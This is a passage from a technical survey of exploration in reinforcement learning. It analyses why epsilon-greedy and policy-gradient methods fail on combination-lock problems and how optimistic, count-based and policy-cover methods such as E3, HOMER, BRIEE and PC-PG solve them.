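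Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the same algorithms become tractable without a teacher or critic, given a simple change to the initial values or to how the task represents reward.

In the lock, changing the initial values does this. Suppose the table starts with ones, the largest possible return, instead of zeros. The learning rate is 1, which is safe because the lock is deterministic, and $\varepsilon$ is 0. The entries for correct actions never fall, because the last one earns 1 and each of the others leads to a state whose best entry is 1. So the learner always has an entry of 1 to follow from the start state. It follows ones until it lands in a state where every entry is already 0, or until it reaches the last step and earns nothing. In both cases, the entry it just used drops to 0.

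Every failed episode therefore rules out at least one wrong entry. The two-action, ten-step lock has 38 entries, of which ten are correct, so this learner fails at most 28 times. If the table started at zero and ties were broken randomly, the same learner would fail about a thousand times before its first success. Adding $\varepsilon = 0.1$ back does little harm because about three in five episodes contain no random deviation, so the learner still opens the lock within 50 episodes on average.

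Changing the reward has a similar effect. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons leave the table at zero but give the learner a reward of $-1$ for every action. Each entry then estimates the negative of the number of actions needed to reach the goal. An untried action's estimate is still zero, as if the goal were no actions away. The learner always takes the action with the highest estimate and never explores at random. In a deterministic problem with $n$ states, each reachable from every other, it reaches the goal within $O(n^3)$ actions. The episodic lock meets this reachability condition if the restart counts as a transition.

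No algorithm that starts without a map of the state space has a better worst-case order than this, because Koenig and Simmons give a state space in which any such algorithm can need $(n^3-n)/6$ steps. Building a map can still save many steps in other state spaces. In another of their examples, with 101 states, Q-learning can need about 62,000 steps, while a learner that records where each action leads needs at most about 4,000. Koenig and Simmons later proved tight bounds for a second algorithm, Heger's Q-hat-learning, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*.

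Both fixes work the same way, by changing how the initial estimates compare with the rewards. Dann and colleagues show this with two reward schemes that give every policy the same return. One gives a reward of 1 at the goal. The other gives 1 for the first correct action and −1 if the learner later leaves the path. With all estimates initialized to zero, epsilon-greedy needs on the order of $H/\varepsilon$ episodes to learn the second scheme, because leaving the path immediately gives −1, while the action that stays on it is still estimated at zero and so looks better. If the estimates start at −1 instead, the reward for leaving is no lower than the initial estimate for staying, and the learning time becomes exponential again.

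Whitehead's theorem still holds, because it assumes that values start at zero and that reward comes only at the goal. But the failure it describes depends on those initial values, not only on $\varepsilon$-greedy action selection. Entries in an optimistic table fall only when the learner tries the corresponding actions, so the table records what has been tried, and acting greedily on it is a form of directed exploration. This exploration has little to do with $\varepsilon$, which could be zero.

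Optimism also requires higher starting values when outcomes are random, because a few unlucky samples can pull down the estimate for a good action. Even-Dar and Mansour proved that purely greedy Q-learning can still succeed in this setting, but Liu and Brunskill point out that the starting values must be of order $V_{\max}/\prod_i (1-\alpha_i)$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and the product runs over the learning rates of all the updates the learner needs. For a hundred updates at a rate of 0.1, this is nearly 38,000 times the largest possible value. A learner that starts with such high estimates explores very aggressively for a long time.

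### Random actions that persist

The third premise, independence, is easy to violate. Suppose a learner with two actions repeats its previous action with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the two uniformly at random. Its next action then matches its previous one 95% of the time.

If the code of the ten-step lock is "right" at every position, this learner opens it in about three episodes on average, compared with 1,024 for independent choices. The learner needs about 400,000 episodes if the code changes action four times, and about $10^{12}$ if it alternates at every step. Jin and colleagues write a single $a^\star$ for the correct action at every step, so their lock, taken literally, has a constant code, and this learner would open it easily.

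Any method of generating random actions gives each of the 1,024 codes some probability, and these probabilities add up to 1, so a method that favours some codes must neglect others. If the code is drawn uniformly at random and the learner does not adapt to what it has seen, every such method has exactly a 1 in 1,024 chance of success in a given episode. Persistent noise often helps in other environments, since a robot crossing a room has to keep going in roughly one direction, but it does not help with a lock whose code is arbitrary. Dann and colleagues therefore classify it as myopic exploration, together with plain epsilon-greedy and softmax (another name for Boltzmann exploration).

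### Where random exploration is enough

Liu and Brunskill studied when a learner can learn efficiently by exploring at random. Their learner chooses actions uniformly at random for a fixed number of steps and then switches to the greedy policy, which amounts to $\varepsilon = 1$ followed by $\varepsilon = 0$. Its success depends on the covering length, the number of steps it needs to try every action in every state with probability at least 1/2. If the covering length is polynomial in the size of the problem, so is the learning time.

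Two properties of the random walk bound the covering length. The first is the long-run share of time the walk spends in each state, which must not be too small for any state. The second is an eigenvalue that measures bottlenecks, which are regions the walk seldom leaves relative to the time it spends in them.

Both are harmless in many familiar problems, often because of a simple symmetry. If each action that leads from one state to another can be paired one-to-one with an action that leads back with the same probability, the walk is equivalent to a walk on an undirected graph, and no state can be exponentially rare. Most grid worlds have this property, but the key lock does not. With ten positions and two actions, a walk that stays at the end when it moves forward from there spends about half its time at the start and 1/1,024 of it in the last state. If a wrong action moves the learner back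 one position instead of to the start, the walk spends equal time in each state, which is why the average time to open the lock falls from 2,046 steps to 110. A learner that knows the way needs only ten steps in both versions, so short distances alone do not make a problem easy to explore.

Liu and Brunskill use the same ideas to explain why deep Q-learning with epsilon-greedy does well on the Atari game Pong but badly on another, Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross several rooms full of traps, and death sends the player back to the start, as in the key lock. For Pong, they argue that the symmetry condition roughly holds. From any angle at which the ball can arrive, some paddle position leads to any other angle. They ignore the ball's speed and the edges of the field and assume a predictable opponent, so their explanation is plausible but not a rigorous derivation.

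The conditions are also stricter than necessary, because a learner doesn't have to try everything if it can find a good policy sooner. They also leave out rewards, which affect how hard the problem is. As the previous section showed, a small reward for each correct action makes the lock easy without changing the transitions.

### The myopic exploration gap

Dann and colleagues bring transitions and rewards together in one quantity, the myopic exploration gap. Take a table of estimates $Q$, its greedy policy $\pi_Q$, and the policy $\tilde\pi_Q$ that actually collects the data, for example $\pi_Q$ with epsilon-greedy deviations. For problems small enough for a table, the gap is

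$$\mathrm{gap}(Q) = \max_{\pi',\; c \ge 1} \; \frac{V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi_Q}}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where, for every step, state and action, the occupancies under $\pi'$ and $\pi_Q$ must be at most $c$ times the occupancy under $\tilde\pi_Q$. The numerator is the improvement that some other policy $\pi'$ offers. The constant $c$ is the price of noticing it, because a situation that $\pi'$ always meets may come up in only one of every $c$ exploratory episodes. The alternative does not have to be the best policy. A modest improvement close to the current behaviour can give a larger gap than a big one far away.

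On the ten-step lock with two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, consider a greedy policy that is wrong only at the last position. Exploration takes the full correct path with probability $0.95^9 \times 0.05$, or 3.2%, so $c$ is about 32 and the gap is 0.18. If the policy is wrong at all ten positions, $c$ is $(A/\varepsilon)^H$, about $10^{13}$, and the gap is

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{H/2} \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

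Both policies have a return of zero, so the shortfall in return alone does not show how hard each one is to correct.

The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the gap. The upper bound requires that the learner refit its estimates to all its data after every episode and that its function class be Bellman complete, as a full table is. The learner then spends at most order $H^2 d/g^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, on estimates whose gap is at least $g$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the problem and is about $SA$ for a table. Copying the lock with consolation rewards $S/2$ times gives a lower bound of order $S/g^2$. The two bounds therefore have the same dependence on the gap and differ only by a polynomial factor and logarithms.

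In the worst case the gap is still at least $(\varepsilon/A)^{H/2}$ times the policy's shortfall, so epsilon-greedy with a suitable $\varepsilon$ always improves eventually. But the guarantee is very weak at long horizons, because the bound on the loss per episode shrinks as $T^{-1/(H+2)}$, where $T$ is now the number of episodes. Halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes when $H = 1$, which matches the one-step guarantee in the background section, and 4,096 times as many when $H = 10$.

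The gap is large when all actions in a state have similar effects on the next state, because every policy then visits much the same states. Well-placed rewards can also make it large. In a grid world that Dann and colleagues describe, the agent has just enough time to reach the goal by the shortest route. With a reward only at the goal, the learning time is exponential in $H$. Adding a small reward every $B$ steps along the route lowers the exponent to $B$. But if the small rewards lead to the wrong corner, the agent follows them, and once it has collected them all, the exponent goes back to $H$.

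In practice, the horizon matters less for epsilon-greedy than how many of its choices the current policy must change at once before its return improves. Suppose a task has 100 steps with two actions at each, and the policy must correct its choices at two particular steps while keeping the other 98 unchanged. With $\varepsilon$ at its best value of 0.04, this happens about once in 18,000 episodes, which a fast simulator can easily run. If the policy must correct ten steps together, the best value is 0.2, and this happens about once in $10^{14}$ episodes.

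The lock is the extreme case in which the agent must make every correction in a single attempt. It shows that epsilon-greedy cannot learn every MDP in polynomial time, but a task with a long horizon and a late reward is not necessarily a lock. The task may have well-placed intermediate rewards, mistakes may be reversible, or the policy may start out nearly right. Dann and colleagues also give a practical reason to keep using simple exploration with large neural networks: the known methods with worst-case guarantees require optimisation or sampling steps that nobody knows how to carry out efficiently.

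## Why policy gradients stall on the same problem

A policy gradient method needs no table of values, so the argument about tied estimates does not apply to it. On the lock, a short calculation gives the exact direction of its policy update.

Let the policy have a parameter $\theta_{h,a}$ for each action $a$ in each good state $g_h$, and let a softmax turn the parameters into probabilities:

$$\pi_h(a \mid g_h) = \frac{e^{\theta_{h,a}}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_{h,b}}}$$

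Write $p_h$ for the probability of the correct action at step $h$. The expected return is the product $p = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_H$. The parameter for the correct action at step $h$ affects only the factor $p_h$, and the derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own parameter is $p_h(1-p_h)$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta_{h,a^\star_h}} = \Big(\prod_{i \neq h} p_i\Big)\, p_h(1-p_h) = p\,(1-p_h)$$

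Parameters for dead states have a derivative of zero, since nothing the learner does there changes the return. For a policy that starts out uniform, the derivative is

$$A^{-H}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{A}\right)$$

With two actions, this is 1/2,048 for ten steps and about 1 in 2 million for twenty.

The derivative is the same at every step, but the factors that produce it differ. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write the softmax gradient as the product of how often the policy visits the state, the probability of the action, and the action's advantage, which is how much more it is worth than the policy's average in that state. In the ten-step lock, a uniform policy visits the first state in every episode, but the correct action there has an advantage of only 1/1,024 because the learner will almost certainly make a mistake later. The correct action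 in the last good state has an advantage of 1/2, but the policy reaches that state in only one of every 512 episodes on average.

A learner that computed this gradient exactly and took steps of size 1 would need about 290 updates to reach a 50% chance of opening the ten-step lock, and about 118,000 for the twenty-step lock. Learners that have to estimate the gradient from episodes do much worse.

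### Batches without a reward

In practice, the learner plays a batch of episodes and averages the update direction over them. Take the twenty-step lock with two actions and a batch of 1,000 episodes. The probability that none of them earns the reward is

$$\left(1 - 2^{-20}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.999$$

Each episode's contribution to the gradient estimate is multiplied by its return, so in 99.9% of batches the estimate is exactly zero and the policy does not change.

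Most implementations subtract a baseline, a prediction of the return, to make the gradient estimate less noisy, but this does not help here. If the baseline is the batch's average return, it is zero, and a learned baseline that starts at zero and is trained only on zero returns stays at zero. A nonzero baseline would make the policy drift in a random direction, because its expected contribution to the gradient is zero.

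For the same reason, the previous section's remedy of a $-1$ reward for every action doesn't help policy gradients, although it makes a Q-learner try new actions. Every episode in the lock has exactly $H$ actions, so this penalty lowers all returns equally and leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

The learner goes through about 1,050 batches on average before it sees a reward. Until then its gradient estimate is zero, so changing the step size has no effect. After the first reward, it improves faster than a Q-learner without replay, because one success raises the probability of the correct action at all twenty positions, while Q-learning raises only the last entry in its Q-table. With a step size of 1, that success raises the chance of opening the lock by about 1% of its previous value. With a step size of 1,000, the chance rises to about 1 in 500, and the next batch will probably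 contain another reward.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, made this point with the three-action lock in which a wrong action moves the learner back one position. With $n$ states, uniform play needs $3(2^n - n - 1)$ steps on average, which is about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for $n = 50$. They observe that an estimate of zero is close to the gradient's true size but contains no information about its direction, which the learner needs. In the twenty-step lock, a zero estimate is off by less than a millionth per parameter.

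A policy gradient can also create an exploration problem. Kakade and Langford give an example with only two states, $i$ and $j$, in which the initial policy is in $i$ 80% of the time and in $j$ 20% of the time. Because staying in $i$ is rewarded, the policy learns to visit $j$ less, which slows learning about what to do in $j$. The share of time in $j$ falls as low as $10^{-7}$, and the average reward stays on a plateau for millions of time units. This happens even with exact gradients and very small steps.

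### A small gradient does not mean a good policy

On the lock, $p(1-p_h)$ is small both when the policy is almost perfect and when it almost never succeeds. A gradient close to zero is therefore a less reliable sign that the search has nearly finished than it is in many optimisation problems. For example, a policy that chooses each correct action with probability 99.95% opens the ten-step lock in 99.5% of episodes, while the uniform policy opens it in 0.1%, but the derivatives are about 0.0005 for both.

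Curvature doesn't reliably distinguish a plateau from an optimum either, because every derivative of the success probability $p$ contains $p$ as a factor. Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result for a chain with four actions and $H+2$ states. If the correct action has probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient and many higher derivatives are no larger than $(1/3)^{H/4}$, while the policy falls short of the best return by roughly $H/8$. The constants are loose, and the theorem covers the gradient only when $H$ is above about 560. The result limits methods that look for a small gradient, but directed exploration can still solve the chain in polynomial time.

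The same paper shows what would have to be true for a small gradient to be good news. Treat the action probabilities themselves as the parameters, and let $\Delta(\pi)$ be the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for a move from $\pi$ to any other policy. For episodes of fixed length, the inequality becomes

$$V^\star - V^\pi \;\le\; \left(\max_{h,s} \frac{d^\star_h(s)}{d^\pi_h(s)}\right) \Delta(\pi)$$

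where $d^\star$ is the occupancy of a best policy. The ratio is large if the best policy often visits a state that the current policy rarely reaches. For uniform play on the ten-step lock, $\Delta(\pi)$ is about 0.01 and the ratio is 512, because the best policy always reaches $g_{10}$. The inequality therefore allows a shortfall of up to 5, on a problem where the return cannot exceed 1.

### Starting from better states

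Kakade and Langford's solution is to change where episodes begin. They assume the learner can draw its starting states from a restart distribution $\mu$, and they optimise the average return from those states instead of from the usual initial state. They argue that the ordinary objective is insensitive to improvements in unlikely states, even when the learner needs those improvements to do well.

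Suppose each episode of the ten-step lock starts in one of the ten good states, chosen at random, and runs to the end. A uniform policy now earns a reward in about one episode in ten, often because the episode started one or two steps from the end. The derivative for the last correct action rises from 0.0005 to 0.05. In the twenty-step lock, it rises by a factor of about 50,000. The learner gets the last position right first, which makes the position before it easier to learn, and so on back to the start.

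The convergence theory for policy gradients relies on this assumption. Agarwal and colleagues bound the number of updates by a polynomial that includes the square of the ratio between the best policy's occupancy and $\mu$. *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient*, by Huang and Jiang, uses the equivalent ratio for episodes of fixed length. On the ten-step lock, this ratio is 10 if $\mu$ is uniform over the good states and 19 if it is uniform over both good and dead states. The learner therefore doesn't need to know which states are good, as long as there are few enough states to start from all of them.

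If there are too many states for that, keeping the ratio small requires a starting distribution built with some knowledge of where a good policy goes. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that a suitable restart distribution can remove the need for explicit exploration. This kind of guarantee shows that policy gradients can improve a policy once the exploration problem has been solved, but not that they solve it themselves. It implies little about a learner that always starts at $g_1$.

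Good starting states are not always enough, either. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct problems with exact gradients, a harmless initial policy and a starting distribution that covers the state space well. The number of updates can still be as large as

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,S^{\,2^{\Omega(1/(1-\gamma))}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of the horizon. One weakness of the softmax is visible in the formula for its gradient, which multiplies each action's advantage by its probability. If early updates make a good action very unlikely, the gradient that should bring it back is also very small.

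The natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, avoids both small factors when its gradients are exact. On the lock, it changes each parameter in proportion to the advantage alone, so the last position starts improving immediately, however rarely the policy reaches it. Agarwal and colleagues show that the method comes within $\delta$ of the best return after at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\delta)$ updates, for any starting distribution. But computing the exact gradient requires the advantages of actions in states the learner may never have visited. A learner estimating them from episodes that start at $g_1$ has no data from the last position. *PC-PG* lists the natural policy gradient among the standard methods that need exponentially many samples.

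### Rewards that point to the dead state

So far the gradient has been tiny but has pointed in the right direction. The two-sided lock in *PC-PG*, described earlier, makes the gradient much larger and reverses its direction. Each correct action gives a reward of $-1/H$, so completing the lock that ends in a reward of 5 returns 4, completing the one that ends in 2 returns 1, and failing immediately returns 0.

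In the better lock on its own, with $H = 5$, ten actions per step and a uniform policy, the first correct action gives a reward of $-0.2$. The learner will probably fail soon afterwards and reaches the final reward too rarely to offset this penalty, so the correct action is worth about $-0.22$ and a wrong one is worth 0. The derivative for the correct action is about $-0.02$. If the only reward were 1 at the end, it would be $+0.000009$. The misleading rewards therefore make the gradient more than two thousand times larger in magnitude and reverse its sign.

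The sampling problem makes this worse because about one episode in ten includes the penalty for the first correct action, while only one in 100,000 includes the reward of 5. The learner quickly gets a consistent signal to leave the correct path, and doing so makes the reward even harder to find. The first correct action becomes worth taking only if the learner has at least about a 54% chance of choosing correctly at each of the four later steps.

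Agarwal and colleagues tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO succeeded in all 20 runs at $H = 2$ and in none at $H = 5$, 10 or 15. Their directed exploration method, PC-PG, succeeded in every run at all four horizons.

The success at $H = 2$ fits the same calculation. Under a uniform policy, the first correct action is still slightly worse than failing, with a value of $-0.05$. But the policy reaches the last position often enough to learn that the correct action there is worth 4.5. Once the probability of that action rises from 10% to just over 11%, the value of the first correct action becomes positive. At $H = 5$, the learner would have to get four later positions right before the penalty made it stop choosing the correct actions.

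Two other experiments in the paper separate the effects of missing and misleading rewards. In a maze where the reward is always zero, PPO gets a gradient of zero, and the share of the maze it visited hardly changed over 10 million steps. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Reaching the top gives a reward of 100, but using the engine carries a small penalty. PPO soon learned to do nothing, and further training did not change this.

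### Entropy bonuses

A common way to keep a policy exploring is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

$$\alpha \sum_a -\pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The weight $\alpha$ scales the entropy bonus, which is largest when all actions are equally likely and has zero gradient there. On a plain lock, a uniform policy that has seen no reward therefore stays uniform. If the policy has drifted towards some actions by chance, the bonus pulls it back to uniform play, which opens the lock with probability $A^{-H}$. The bonus keeps the learner from doing much worse than uniform play but doesn't help it do better.

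With misleading rewards, a small entropy bonus may not provide this protection. In the two-sided lock with $H = 5$, suppose the learner has learned only that the first correct action reduces reward by 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the policy that best balances reward and entropy takes this action with probability about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability is about 8%, close to that of a uniform policy, and the learner again needs some 100,000 episodes or more to succeed.

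Agarwal and colleagues also note that entropy always lies between 0 and $\log A$, which limits the bonus for keeping an action's probability above zero. They instead use a "log barrier", a penalty that grows without bound as any action's probability approaches zero, and prove that softmax policy gradient then converges in polynomial time. They left open whether an entropy bonus could do the same. Even the log barrier needs a starting distribution that covers the states the best policy visits.

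A bonus for the entropy of the states visited, unlike one for the entropy of the actions taken, rewards reaching rare states, so it is a form of directed exploration. An agent that chooses actions uniformly at random on the two-action lock is in the good state half the time at step 2 but only a quarter of the time at step 3, so it would have to stay on the path longer to spread its visits more evenly. Huang and Jiang show how to compute policy gradients for objectives of this type.

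### Curricula of growing length

A curriculum trains the learner on easy versions of a task before hard ones. For the lock, the natural curriculum starts with one position and adds another each time the learner masters the current length. This keeps $p$ large in the derivative $p(1-p_h)$. If a learner gets each of the first 19 positions right with probability 95% and is uniform on the twentieth, it opens the twenty-step lock in about 19% of episodes. The derivative for the new position is then 0.09, about 200,000 times larger than for a learner starting from scratch.

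*TorsionNet* (Gogineni, Xu et al., 2020), a paper about finding the stable shapes of molecules, analyses this case. Its $t$-th lock has $t$ states and lasts $t$ steps. A wrong action keeps the learner where it is, so one mistake leaves too few steps to finish. The learner samples policies at random, but only from those that agree with what it learned on the shorter locks. It needs on the order of $AT^3$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, to solve all locks up to length $T$, whereas exploring only the longest lock at random takes on the order of $2^T$ samples.

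In the standard lock, each new length adds one unknown action, so a learner that remembers the earlier correct actions and tries each candidate once needs at most $A$ episodes per length. With two actions, it solves every length up to twenty in at most 420 steps, while choosing actions uniformly at random takes about 21 million steps on the twenty-step lock alone.

The result depends on two assumptions. The correct actions must be the same in the short and long locks, because otherwise the learner carries over the wrong code. Someone who knows which states count as progress must also provide the short locks, each with a reward at its end. The original problem lacks these rewards for completing each prefix of the code. A curriculum therefore makes random exploration sufficient by adding outside knowledge. This is reasonable for molecules, since chemists can order them by the number of rotatable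 bonds.

Gogineni and colleagues also trained PPO on a grid world, moving the goal further from the start in stages and passing the network's parameters from each stage to the next. Performance on the distant goals improved as the curriculum advanced. This is weaker evidence about locks than the bound, because an agent in a grid world can undo its mistakes. But the neural network did carry over what it learned without anyone explicitly restricting the policies it could choose.

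## Directed exploration opens the lock, and what it costs

Epsilon-greedy and policy-gradient learners start every episode in $g_1$ and see each state they pass through. With the same access, a learner that directs its exploration can open a lock with a hundred steps and ten actions in fewer than 2,000 episodes, while uniform play needs $10^{100}$ on average. Epsilon-greedy and policy-gradient learners therefore fail because they leave to chance which states their data will cover, not because they have to collect it themselves.

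### An optimistic learner on a small lock

This learner builds a model of the lock by recording the reward and next state for each action it tries. It assumes that every untried action leads to a return of 1, the maximum possible. Before each episode, it computes the value of every state in the model, working backwards from the last step, and during the episode it always takes the action with the highest value. Optimistic initial values had a similar effect on Q-learning, but Q-learning passes new information back only one step per visit, while planning passes it all the way back to the start before the next episode.

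Suppose the lock has three steps and two actions, 0 and 1. The code is 1-0-1, and the learner takes action 0 when two actions tie.

| Episode | Actions | States | Reward | What the learner can now rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | $g_1, d_2, d_3$ | 0 | Action 0 in $d_3$ |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | $g_1, d_2, d_3$ | 0 | Both actions in $d_3$ |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | $g_1, d_2, d_3$ | 0 | Both actions in $d_2$, so action 0 in $g_1$ |
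| 4 | 1, 0, 0 | $g_1, g_2, g_3$ | 0 | Action 0 in $g_3$ |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | $g_1, g_2, g_3$ | 1 | |

The learner has to explore the dead states once, which takes three episodes, because it cannot identify them in advance. Each later wrong guess takes only one episode, because it leads to a part of the dead chain already mapped as worthless.

A short proof shows that the number of failures stays small on every lock. The learner's values are

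$$\bar Q_h(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is untried in } s \\ r + \max_{a'} \bar Q_{h+1}(s',a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ and $s'$ are the recorded reward and next state, and nothing follows the last step. Working back from that step, $\bar Q$ is never below the true value $Q^\star$. Now take an episode in which the learner tries nothing new. Transitions are deterministic, so the map predicts the whole episode correctly, and the return equals the learner's estimate for the start state. That estimate is at least the best possible return, so the episode is optimal.

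Every failed episode must therefore include a new state-action pair. The lock has $2H-1$ states with $A$ actions each, so fewer than $2HA$ episodes can fail. For $H = 100$ and $A = 10$, the exact limit is 1,990.

The same proof shows that in any deterministic MDP with $S$ states, not just a lock, this learner has at most $SA$ suboptimal episodes if it knows the largest possible return. The learner must recognise a state when it sees it again, and an action must have the same effect each time it is taken in that state.

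### When one try is not enough

If actions have random effects, the average outcome after $n$ tries of an action is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner adds a bonus of $c/\sqrt{n}$ to its estimate of the action's value. With a large enough $c$, the estimate plus the bonus is above the true value with high probability. If the learner then does worse than the optimal policy, it must be visiting state-action pairs with large bonuses, and each visit to a pair shrinks its bonus. Over $K$ visits to one pair, the bonuses add up to about $2c\sqrt{K}$, so the average bonus per visit is about $2c/\sqrt{K}$, which falls towards zero as $K$ grows.

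*PC-PG* (Agarwal et al.) lists several algorithms of this kind, all with sample bounds polynomial in $S$, $A$, $H$ and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in return.

Kearns and Singh's Explicit Explore or Exploit algorithm, or $E^3$, separates exploring from earning reward. In an unfamiliar state, the learner takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action often enough to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities accurately, the state counts as known. The learner then builds a model of the known states, with one extra state standing for everything else, and makes an exploitation plan that maximises the estimated reward among the known states and an exploration plan that maximises the chance of reaching the extra state.

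At least one of these plans must be useful. Let $G$ be the largest return possible within the planning horizon, and suppose that every policy confined to the known states falls short of the best return by more than $\alpha$. The best policy must then get at least $\alpha$ of its expected return from runs that leave the known states. No run returns more than $G$, so these runs have a total probability of at least $\alpha/G$, and the exploration plan leaves the known states with at least that probability. On the lock, a learner that knows the first five good states and the dead chain has an exploitation plan with a return of 0 and an exploration plan that reaches $g_6$ with certainty.

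Each state needs only a limited number of visits before it becomes known, so exploration ends after a polynomial number of actions. The polynomial is enormous, however. Leaving out a constant, the variance of the rewards and a logarithm, the proof requires

$$\left(\frac{S\,T\,G}{\epsilon}\right)^4$$

tries of each action in each state, where $T$ is the planning horizon. With $S = 199$, $T = 100$, $G = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$, on a lock where one try would do. The theorem establishes how the number of tries grows, but it is far too loose to predict how many a learner will need.

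### Policy covers

A learner can also remember how to get to places. A policy cover is a set of policies that together reach every reachable state. In the definition from *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, $\eta(s)$ is the highest probability with which any policy reaches state $s$, and a set $\Psi$ is an $\alpha$-policy cover if

$$\max_{\pi \in \Psi} \Pr{}_\pi(s) \ge \alpha\,\eta(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

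A policy that enters the code and another that gets the first action wrong together cover the whole standard lock with $\alpha = 1$. A learner that alternates between them on the hundred-step lock reaches $g_{100}$ in half its episodes. With ten actions, uniform play reaches $g_{100}$ in an episode with probability $10^{-99}$.

The learner doesn't have the code at the start, so it builds the cover one step at a time. Given one policy that reaches $g_h$ and one that reaches $d_h$, it follows either of them at random, takes a single random action and observes the next state. Because only one action is random, it reaches $g_{h+1}$ with probability $1/(2A)$, however large $h$ is. It then saves the policy that got there before trying the next step. With ten actions, each step takes 20 episodes on average, so all hundred take about 2,000.

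A finished policy cover can replace the restart distribution that Kakade and Langford had to assume, because the learner can follow the cover's policies to reach any step. The same cover works for any reward function because it is built without using rewards.

### Exploring when no observation repeats

These methods all depend on recognising states. In the diabolical lock, the noisy observations never repeat, so the learner can't use visit counts to decide where to go until it can decode the hidden state. But to learn to decode a state, the learner needs data from that state, and it needs the decoder to plan a way there.

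HOMER, the algorithm that Misra and colleagues propose, alternates between the two tasks. At each step, it uses its current cover to collect transitions, each with an observation, an action and the next observation. In about half of them, it replaces the next observation with one from a different transition. It then trains a classifier to tell the genuine transitions from the altered ones, and the classifier has to compress the next observation into one of a few labels.

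The classifier can give observations of the same hidden state one label without losing accuracy, because what came before them is equally useful for distinguishing each one from a fake. A good state and a dead state usually need separate labels, because a correct action in a good state never leads to the dead state. HOMER trains one policy to reach each label, adds these policies to the cover and moves on to the next step.

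HOMER's labels reflect how the environment changes from state to state, not what the observations look like. On the hundred-step lock, the two good states at step 8 happened to have the same correct action, and HOMER gave them a single label. Compressing the observations instead can fail badly. In an example from Misra and colleagues, one bit of the observation shows the state and the others are coin flips, so a one-bit summary that keeps a coin flip reconstructs the observation as well as one that keeps the state.

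BRIEE, the algorithm of Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, learns a decoder and then goes back to counting. A second network searches for a function of the next observation whose average the current decoder cannot predict. BRIEE adjusts the decoder until it can predict every function found so far, and stops when the search finds nothing more. The bonus is then

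$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\lambda + N(\hat z, a)}}$$

where $N(\hat z, a)$ counts how often the learner has tried action $a$ in observations with the decoded state $\hat z$, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants within each round. BRIEE works on all steps at once and uses rewards as it finds them, whereas HOMER finishes its cover first.

Both groups tested their algorithms on the diabolical lock with ten actions. Misra and colleagues stopped each run after 10 million episodes and counted a lock as solved when the learner reached half the best return. Zhang and colleagues required the best return, but reused the earlier results for HOMER and one baseline.

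| Method | Longest horizon solved |
|---|---|
| PCID, an earlier decoding method | None |
| PPO and A2C, two policy gradient methods | 3 |
| LSVI-UCB with random features | 12 |
| PPO and A2C with an RND bonus | 25 |
| HOMER | 100 |
| BRIEE | 100 |

LSVI-UCB is a bonus method that must be given good features, and random ones were not enough. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. It adds a bonus to the reward where the imitation is poor, which suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. PPO got much further with this bonus than with its own randomness alone, but it still failed at horizons of 50 and 100. BRIEE needed fewer episodes than HOMER at every horizon tested, up to the maximum of 100.

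Zhang and colleagues also changed the lock at $H = 30$ so that it rewarded every correct action. BRIEE learned this version about twice as fast as the one with misleading rewards, and needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than PPO. The added rewards would not help HOMER, because it explores without using rewards.

### Remembering old policies and comparing models

PC-PG combines a policy cover with an exploration bonus. The learner stores every policy it has trained and starts each new round of policy optimisation from states that the stored policies reach. It earns a bonus for actions that those policies have rarely tried or, when the inputs are too varied to count, for inputs whose features differ from those already collected.

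PC-PG does not learn these features. In the two-sided lock experiment, its input already identified the lock, state and step, so its perfect success rate is evidence about exploration but not much evidence about decoding. In the same experiment, PPO with an RND bonus succeeded in 75% of runs at $H = 2$ and in 40% to 55% at horizons of 5, 10 and 15. The bonus led PPO to the end of one lock, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and it stopped visiting the other lock, where the larger reward might be. A learner that keeps its old policies avoids this problem because it can still use them to reach the other lock.

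Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, extends $E^3$ to neural networks. Neural-E3 trains several models of the environment on the same data and searches for a policy under which their predictions disagree. Where two predictions disagree, at least one is wrong, so following that policy produces data that can correct it. When no policy produces much disagreement, the learner switches to maximizing reward. The method can fail if all the models make the same mistake about a part of the environment the learner has never visited, although ensembles of four to eight models were enough in the experiments.

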